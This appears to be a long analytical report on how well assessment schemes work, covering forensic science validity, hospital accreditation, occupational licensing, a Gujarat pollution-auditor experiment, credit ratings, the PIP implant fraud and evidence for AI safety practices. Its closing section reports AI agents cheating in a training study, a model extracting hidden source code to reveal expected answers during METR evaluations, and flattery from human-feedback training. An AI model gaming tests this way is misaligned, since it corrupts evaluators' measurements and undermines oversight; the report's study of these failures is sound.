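PCAST judged DNA analysis foundationally valid for samples from one person and for simple mixtures from two. The laboratory steps are precisely defined, and genetic databases show how rarely two people share a profile. The greater danger is human error. German police spent years hunting a woman whose DNA had turned up at more than 40 crime scenes, before they found that she had contaminated their swabs while working in the factory that made them.

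DNA mixtures from three or more people are harder to interpret. The usual method required examiners to decide which genetic variants to include in the calculation. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 experts the DNA evidence from a real rape case, without telling them about the other evidence. Only one agreed with the original examiners that the suspect could have contributed to the sample, and 12 excluded him.

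Texas was one of the three states that already required accreditation, but the extent of the problem with its DNA mixture calculations emerged only when some prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate old results in 2015. In one case, the probability of a chance match changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36 because the laboratories had changed how they calculated it. The state's own laboratory system listed more than 24,000 mixture cases for possible review. PCAST found that the old method was not valid and that newer software was valid for some three-person mixtures.

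Fingerprint comparison passed, although its error rate was much higher than most jurors would expect. The table shows how often examiners in the main studies wrongly matched items from different sources, as a share of the comparisons in which they reached a conclusion.

| Study | Errors | Estimated rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
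| Miami-Dade police, fingerprints (2014) | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Ames Laboratory, firearms (2014) | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |
| Four older firearms studies combined | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |

In the Miami-Dade study, 35 of the 42 errors looked like clerical slips. Without them, the upper bound would be 1 in 73, but PCAST refused to drop them because researchers should not change the rules after seeing the results. (A clerical slip can also send an innocent person to prison.)

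Firearms comparison failed. The older studies reported almost no errors, but they gave examiners a small set of bullets or cartridge cases together with samples from every gun that could have fired them. An examiner could pick the closest match each time, and each answer narrowed the options for the rest. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center compared this to solving a Sudoku. His centre helped fund the Ames study, in which each comparison was independent and samples from the right gun were often missing. The error rate was about 80 times higher than in the older studies.

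PCAST judged that firearms comparison had not been shown to be valid because only one suitable study existed and it wanted at least two. It never said what error rate would be too high. Fingerprint comparison passed, even though the upper bound on the error rate was 1 in 18 in the worse of its two studies, compared with 1 in 46 in the firearms study. Requiring a second study is sensible, but a scheme for grading methods also needs to set an acceptable error rate for a given use.

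The Ames figures also show why PCAST needed its second test, since the average error rate across examiners is a poor guide to the accuracy of the one who testifies. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. Each examiner made about ten comparisons between different guns, so those five were wrong about 40% of the time, while the rest were wrong about once in a thousand comparisons.

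### Bite marks

Bite-mark comparison did worst. It assumes that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records the differences. A widely cited 1984 paper put the chance of two people having the same bite at less than one in six trillion, but it assumed without evidence that the measurements were independent. Researchers later scanned 344 sets of teeth and found 32 five-tooth matches, although the older model put the chance of finding even one at less than one in a million.

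In a 2010 study, examiners had to say which of three people, if any, had made bites in the skin of live pigs. Board-certified dentists wrongly named one of the three 17% of the time when the bites were made by a fourth person whose teeth they had not seen.

Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty studied an earlier step. They showed photographs of 100 injuries to dentists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology. The dentists had to say whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite mark, and whether they could make out arches and individual teeth. The 38 who finished the study agreed unanimously on the first question in only 4 cases. At least 90% of them agreed on all three questions in only 8 cases.

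All 38 dentists had a certificate of competence in bite-mark analysis, but they still disagreed on what a bite mark looks like. In a smaller Australian study, the most experienced dentists tended to disagree the most.

PCAST thought the method had little chance of becoming valid and advised against spending much on developing it. It also wanted an agency with no stake in the outcome to keep reviewing forensic methods. It proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards and would have no regulatory role. According to NIST, Congress began funding such reviews in fiscal 2018, and the first four covered DNA mixtures, bite marks, digital evidence and firearms.

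The NIST review *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023) found no adequate support for any of the method's three premises: that each person's teeth are unique, that skin accurately records these differences, and that analysts can interpret them correctly. Public comments on the draft led only to minor updates. A research-needs form that NIST published later still lists validity studies as a need, and whoever completed it knew of no unpublished work under way.

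### The objections

Prosecutors and laboratories quickly objected to the PCAST report. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama expressing "substantial concern" about its logic. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) complained that PCAST had cast commonly used disciplines in an unfavourable light.

Critics argued that PCAST took too narrow a view of admissible evidence. American courts let experts testify based on training and experience, and judges don't usually require a published error rate. A black-box study may also misrepresent a good laboratory, where a second examiner checks each match before anyone reports it. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners reviewed 15 of the false matches and repeated none of them.

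PCAST agreed that judges should decide admissibility and that experience can qualify a surgeon to judge another surgeon's work. But even a lifetime of casework won't show how often different guns leave similar marks if nobody knows which answers were right. A second examiner may find the same pairs difficult and make the same mistakes, so PCAST wanted studies of how much second examiners help. This seems right, although the Miami-Dade results suggest that checking could help a lot.

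The FBI also said that PCAST had overlooked studies that met its criteria. In an addendum responding to such criticism, PCAST (2017) said it had asked for these studies and that the Justice Department had eventually answered that it had none to add.

### How to count "inconclusive"

A harder dispute is how to count inconclusive answers when calculating an error rate. In the Ames study, examiners called 735 of the 2,178 comparisons between different guns inconclusive. PCAST left these out of the error rate, because prosecutors seldom use an inconclusive result against a defendant. Its example was a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false matches and no correct answers. Counting all 1,000 would give an error rate of 1%, although every conclusion the method reached was wrong.

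The dispute grew after a second study by the FBI and Ames Laboratory, which Keith Monson and colleagues published in 2023. When examiners compared bullets from different guns, they made 20 false matches and 961 correct eliminations, and called 1,861 comparisons inconclusive. The error rate depends almost entirely on how the inconclusive comparisons are counted.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | First study (cartridge cases) | Second study (bullets) |
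|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Leave them out | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Count them as errors | 35% | 66% |

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake if the marks were clear enough to support a conclusion. They also worried that examiners who know they are in a study can avoid errors by answering "inconclusive" on difficult pairs, but then reach conclusions on similar pairs in real cases. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler replied that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer cannot be false, though it may be unhelpful and researchers should report how often it happens.

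Arkes and Koehler seem right that 66% is a poor estimate of how often examiners identify the wrong gun. But in the first Ames study, examiners gave inconclusive answers for 34% of the pairs from different guns and only about 1% of the pairs from the same gun, so an inconclusive answer was fairly strong evidence that the guns were different. A jury that hears "inconclusive" is unlikely to understand it that way. The imbalance arises partly because some laboratories require very strong evidence before ruling a gun out. Researchers can avoid much of the argument by publishing all the counts, as these two studies did.

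### Blind proficiency tests

Unlike a black-box study, which measures examiners in general, a proficiency test can show whether a particular examiner is competent. Accredited laboratories already run proficiency tests, but examiners usually know which cases are tests, and the tests are often easy. The president of the leading American test supplier told a federal commission that "easy tests are favored by the community".

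In a blind test, a manager slips a made-up case into the examiner's ordinary work. American airport security runs a similar test by sending weapons through its scanners in luggage, and an AI auditor could be tested on models with planted faults. A blind test covers the whole laboratory, including how staff log evidence and what they tell the examiner about the suspect. That information can change the examiner's conclusion. In one small experiment, five fingerprint examiners looked again at pairs they had matched in real cases years earlier. The researchers led them to believe that the prints came from a notorious FBI misidentification, and four of the five no longer declared a match.

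Blind tests are hard to arrange because the fake evidence has to look real and somebody has to keep the results out of police databases. PCAST therefore did not want to make them compulsory in 2016, but it expected large laboratories to use them widely within five years. This doesn't seem to have happened. The best-known exception is the Houston Forensic Science Center, which replaced the police laboratory that had failed so badly. Its managers reported on 51 blind firearms cases submitted between 2015 and 2021. Examiners made no false matches or false eliminations, but they called about 40% of comparisons inconclusive. The absence of errors is encouraging, though the sample is far too small to rule out an error rate like the one in the Ames study.

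### The English and Welsh code

England and Wales have tried to make validation part of accreditation. Under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, the regulator issued a code of practice that took effect in October 2023. For many kinds of forensic work, the code requires accreditation, usually to ISO/IEC 17025 and usually from UKAS. It also sets out what validation involves in much more detail than the international standard does.

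The laboratory must first set out what the police and courts need from the method, then turn those needs into requirements it can test. It must choose its pass marks before testing starts, use material that resembles real casework, and record the method's limitations. If a laboratory puts an investigation or trial at risk, the regulator can order it to stop the work until it has fixed the problem. A court may take a breach of the code into account, but a breach does not automatically make evidence inadmissible.

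This closes much of the gap that ISO/IEC 17025 leaves open, because an assessor now has something specific to check. But a single laboratory can't easily run the thousands of comparisons needed to show that a judgement-based method has a low error rate. It can adopt another body's validation and verify that it gets similar results, but that helps only if someone has done the large study. The code requires laboratories to look for this evidence, but others still have to fund most of it.

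### Courts and laboratories by 2026

Ely, who ran an ethics centre for state prosecutors, pointed out at the time that PCAST's conclusions did not bind prosecutors or courts, although defence lawyers were likely to use them. The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility, but it later told its examiners not to claim a zero error rate or absolute certainty.

The federal courts tightened their rule on expert evidence in December 2023. The side calling an expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method. That year, Maryland's highest court held in *Abruquah v. State* that an examiner should not have given an unqualified opinion that bullets came from the defendant's gun. In 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals went further in *State v. Adams*, holding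 that the state had not shown that the usual method of firearms comparison is scientifically valid. Many other courts still admit firearms evidence, often with limits on what the examiner may say.

Courts have been slow to correct older cases. Jimmie Duncan had been on death row in Louisiana since 1998 for a murder conviction in which prosecutors relied on a dentist's bite-mark evidence. A Louisiana judge threw out the conviction in April 2025.

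## Do accreditation and licensing improve results, and what corrupts them?

Accreditation might improve a laboratory's work even if the accreditor never tests the laboratory's methods, because people tend to take more care when they might be inspected. Hospitals are the best place to look for this effect because accreditors have inspected them for decades and health services keep good records of patient deaths.

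### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

An American hospital needs outside approval before it can treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It can pay a private accreditor or have a state agency inspect it. About three-quarters use an accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, which has more than 80% of the market. Accreditors look mainly at how a hospital is run and less at how its patients fare.

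*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies reviewed. The study used Medicare records of about 4.2 million admissions in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six operations, and adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses and for each hospital's size, type and location.

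| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) |

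Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is a little stronger than their numbers support. Because they made four main comparisons, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by four, and the result for medical deaths (P = 0.03) missed the stricter threshold. Missing it doesn't show that the difference is zero. If the difference were real and accreditation caused it, there would be one fewer death per 250 medical admissions.

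But it may well have another cause. Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, and richer ones are probably more likely to. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for such a large difference. Patients also rated the accredited hospitals slightly worse, at 3.2 stars out of five, compared with 3.4 for the state-inspected ones.

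State agencies also inspect hospitals, so Lam and colleagues were comparing two kinds of inspection. We can learn little from their results about what would happen if nobody inspected hospitals.

The choice of private accreditor seems to matter even less. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared the Joint Commission with one competitor on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference only in deaths from heart failure. At the usual threshold, about one in 24 comparisons would be significant by chance.

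Defenders of accreditation say the wider literature is more favourable. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, cited a count in which 135 of 170 studies favoured accreditation or certification and 4 were negative. He also argued that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. This is reasonable, but it implies that accreditation is not designed to improve patient survival.

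As with therapies, counting favourable studies gives good and bad designs equal weight. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and 5 reported none. Several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that met most of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer. A hospital organised enough to meet most standards is probably better run in other ways too. A South Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, found fewer deaths from heart attack and stroke after accreditation than before. But treatment for both conditions has been improving for decades, so deaths might have fallen without accreditation.

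### What inspectors change

The Joint Commission does not tell hospitals which week its inspectors will come. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used this to compare Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and after it. The study covered admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

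Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%, although the confidence interval for the difference ran from almost zero to 0.74 percentage points.

This design is better than comparing accredited hospitals with unaccredited ones, because a hospital's wealth, size and location don't change from one week to the next, and the timing of heart attacks doesn't depend on inspections. Admissions didn't change significantly during inspections, so hospitals apparently weren't turning sick patients away.

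The improvement had no obvious connection with what the inspectors were checking. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers thought doctors and nurses were more alert because somebody was watching. Mortality returned to its usual level when the inspectors left. So the study is fairly good evidence that surprise visits affect behaviour, but it does little to show that hospitals benefit from the accreditor's standards.

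Only a controlled trial can test a whole accreditation programme properly, and there have been very few. In their Cochrane review, *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey (2016) found two controlled studies of inspection that met their criteria.

A randomised trial tested an accreditation programme in 20 South African public hospitals. After two years, the hospitals in the programme had raised their compliance with the accreditor's standards from 48% to 78%, while the control hospitals stayed at 43%. The researchers also measured eight indicators of the quality of care, but did not report death rates. The median improvement on the indicators was 2.4%, and only one was clearly better in the accreditation group.

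The other study tracked infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in all of England's acute hospital trusts. Infections were already falling when a national inspection programme began, and they didn't fall faster afterwards.

Flodgren and colleagues gave the evidence from both studies GRADE's lowest rating, very low certainty, so neither shows that inspection fails. But the South African result is what one would expect if hospitals' compliance with standards improves more than their care does.

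### Licensed occupations

Licensing is harder to study because a licence is usually compulsory for everyone in an occupation, so there is no unlicensed group to compare. Economists have instead compared places that passed licensing laws at different times, or places with stricter and looser rules.

One of the clearest gains from licensing comes from midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, many American states began to require midwives to hold a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared changes in maternal deaths in places that adopted such a law with changes elsewhere over the same years, and estimated that licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. In the 1920s roughly 7 American women died for every 1,000 births, so this would be about one death avoided in every 2,000 births. The effect on midwives' own patients was presumably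 larger, because doctors attended many of the births, and most of them by the end of the period.

This method removes fixed differences between places, but the estimate would be misleading if the places that licensed midwives were improving in other ways at the same time, for example by building clinics. If the estimate is right, one likely reason is that the basics of safe delivery, such as washing hands and calling a doctor when labour went wrong, were already well established by 1900. Many midwives had no formal training, and a licensing law could make them learn practices that worked.

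Stricter licensing of dentists shows no such benefit. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, examined the dental records of several hundred new US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different licensing rules. Recruits from the stricter states did not have healthier teeth, but dental care in those states cost more. The sample was small, and young recruits are not typical patients. Every state licensed its dentists, so the comparison can't show what abolishing licences would do. It suggests only that making an existing examination harder may raise prices without improving care.

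Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about home repairs in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*. On an online platform for hiring tradespeople, stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. Customers paid much more attention to reviews and prices than to licences. Customer ratings are a weak measure of safety, though, because a customer can tell whether an electrician was punctual but not whether the wiring will start a fire in ten years.

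These studies are compatible. Licensing seems most likely to help when good practice is known, many practitioners don't follow it and customers can't tell who does. The first condition is the hardest for a young field to meet. A licensing exam written before anyone has tested the practices would still restrict entry and raise prices, even if it didn't improve results.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Under any standard, the assessor has to report honestly on whether a firm meets it, which is difficult when the firm chooses and pays the assessor. The best evidence on how to solve this problem comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a field experiment run with the state pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

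Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the regulator. The scheme looked strict on paper. Auditors needed suitable degrees and a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years, which they could lose for filing false reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

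But everyone involved considered the reports unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. In the teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers complained that the scheme was useless because the regulator did nothing with the reports. They went to court to end the scheme and lost.

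The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
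- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so that the average stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, which let the researchers compare what auditors had written with what was coming out of the factories.

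Under the old system, the auditors' readings for airborne particles clustered just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it. When the engineers measured the same emissions, only 19% of the readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Some auditors even seem to have reported clean factories as only just compliant, probably because they saved money by making up readings instead of taking them.

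The table gives the results for all pollutants together.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit (the gap) | 29% | 5% |

The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. These firms already knew how to do an honest audit, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors moving to the new system.

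About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it was concentrated in the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 3 percentage points, which could have been chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator rarely took severe action against factories slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, so only the worst polluters had reason to fear an accurate report. If the regulator had ignored the reports, honest auditing might have changed nothing.

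The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports. A few control factories with extremely high readings account for part of it, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine. They also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

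The researchers tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. They have indirect evidence that accuracy pay helped, because reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began and didn't jump in the control group. Something else could have changed at the same time, though. The experiment also ended after two years, and over a longer period factories might have learned to bribe the engineers who did the re-checks.

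A 2015 post on the blog gulzar05 argued that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors are more honest than auditors whom the factory picks and pays. The writer called the old system a straw man and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. The direction of the result may have been predictable. But Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where anyone other than the audited party hired the auditor, and audited parties usually hire their own auditors in accounting and product certification. The experiment also gave the regulator a measure of how bad its reports were.

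According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new rules require random assignment and re-checks, which are only part of the package the researchers tested.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, the companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies, while investors and regulators relied on the ratings. Regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a rating partly served as an official certificate.

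The worst failures were in bonds backed by mortgages. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and divided the income into layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layer would lose money only if very many borrowers defaulted. Banks then pooled the riskier layers from different deals and divided them again to create collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Rating agencies gave much of this repackaged debt their top rating, AAA.

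The safety of the top layer depended on how likely the loans were to fail together. Suppose a product contains ten mortgage bonds, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the top layer loses money only if at least six fail. If they fail independently, the chance of this is about 1 in 7,000. If they either all fail or all survive, depending on whether house prices fall nationally, the chance is 1 in 10. The agencies had little recent experience of such a fall and gave it too little weight in their models.

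The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its AAA rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

The first step that failed was the method. An honest agency with the same model would have made many of the same mistakes.

Payment by issuers probably made credit ratings worse, because an agency that adopted a more cautious model risked losing business to one that hadn't. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the team that monitored existing CDO ratings judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so the agency employed people who could have given better ratings. Strobl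 and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings for the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Official recognition of rating agencies did not correct their method either. In 2006 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, more power over the agencies but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board choose which agency would rate each mortgage-backed or similar product, as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC did not adopt the plan.

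### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. To sell them in the European Union, it needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private firm that a government has designated to assess medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay their own notified body, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

PIP's paperwork described an approved medical silicone, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

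TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times over about ten years and announced every visit in advance. It assessed the company's quality system and design documents, but it did not test the implants or examine the company's business records. A German patient who sued argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or look through business records. They had to do so only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Detection therefore depended on evidence they were unlikely to find without looking for it.

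The failure here was in checking that the product matched its description. Unlike the failure of the credit ratings, it had little to do with an untested method, since a laboratory could have identified the wrong silicone. It is less clear how much the payment arrangement mattered. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, and a government inspector would probably also have missed the fraud if he had announced his visits and read only the documents. But a firm that depends on its client's fees has little reason to do expensive tests that the law doesn't require. European rules now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years, and to test samples.

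### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence favours several ways of designing an assessment scheme, though it is stronger for some than for others.

| Design feature | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the assessed firm chooses and pays the assessor | Gujarat experiment | Good for the whole package, unknown for this part alone |
| Independent re-checks of a random sample | Gujarat experiment | The same |
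| Higher pay for accurate assessors | Jump in reported pollution when accuracy pay began | Suggestive |
| Unannounced visits | Deaths in inspection weeks; PIP | Fairly good for a brief effect, weak for a lasting one |
| Penalties that follow from a bad report | Dirtiest Gujarat factories cleaned up most | Suggestive |
| Direct tests of the product or outcome | PIP; South African hospitals | Weak, from one fraud and one small trial |

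The parts of the Gujarat package probably depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, those known for leniency will get more work even if someone occasionally re-checks their readings. An assigned auditor who is paid well can still invent readings if nobody re-checks them. A government that copied only the cheapest part when assigning auditors to AI developers could therefore get much less than the experiment suggests.

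Assigning auditors also has drawbacks in complicated fields. Learning a large company's systems takes longer than sampling a chimney, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for work such as financial auditing. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors; in Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the experiment.

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could take a fresh sample and measure the pollutant by an accepted method, whereas there is no accepted method for comparing bite marks.

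## How strong is the evidence for AI developers' safety practices?

Outsiders can re-check some AI safety practices fairly easily, for example by attacking a developer's filter and counting how often it fails. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its users.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the field with guidance from over 100 experts and found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice. An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attributes the uncertainty partly to a lack of shared measures of how safeguards perform. The overall finding seems fair, but the evidence is much better for some practices than for others.

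### Safety training

A newly built language model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This clearly changes how models behave. But people can only reward answers that look good to them, and Bengio and colleagues list flattery of the user as a side effect.

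*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best recent test of whether training can reduce particular faults. It studied ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. AI agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 invented the training methods. Each agent proposed one, used it to train the small model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and tried again.

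The researchers scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

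The researchers hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents, and the leading method beat the original model on all ten. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they reduced the fault when another AI system probed the models in open-ended conversations, which the researchers had not used to choose the leading methods. But when agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. An accreditor who set every developer the same fixed test could expect a similar result.

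The agents' methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, but this comparison is weak because each researcher had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases in 1,601, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

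In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic. The team has published its code, but no outside group seems to have repeated the work yet. The team didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and its method works only on faults that somebody already knows how to measure. So there is good evidence that training can reduce a known fault, but little evidence that it prevents faults nobody has thought to look for.

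### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, and developers use the result to decide which protections to apply. For example, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it meets another, similar condition. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model is OpenAI's first to reach this level.

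A model may do well on these tests but give little help in real life, or the tests may miss an ability the model has.

Benchmarks are prone to both errors. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, examines whether the benchmarks measure what they are meant to (construct validity). Only about 16% of the articles used a statistical test to compare models. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can often answer multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts. They also describe a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores barely changed.

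Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has caused particular alarm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores translate into real help. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models without their safety classifiers (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the people who judged success did not know who had used AI.

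Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

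The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated what a beginner could do with mid-2025 models. In GRADE's terms, the benchmarks were indirect evidence. The few earlier hands-on studies were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, which are much more capable.

METR, an independent evaluator, had a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives models software tasks and compares their success with how long each task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time.

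GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
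| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Firearms researchers had a similar argument over inconclusive answers. Here, leaving out the disputed attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so the middle interval extends to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

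METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement provided little of the evidence for it.

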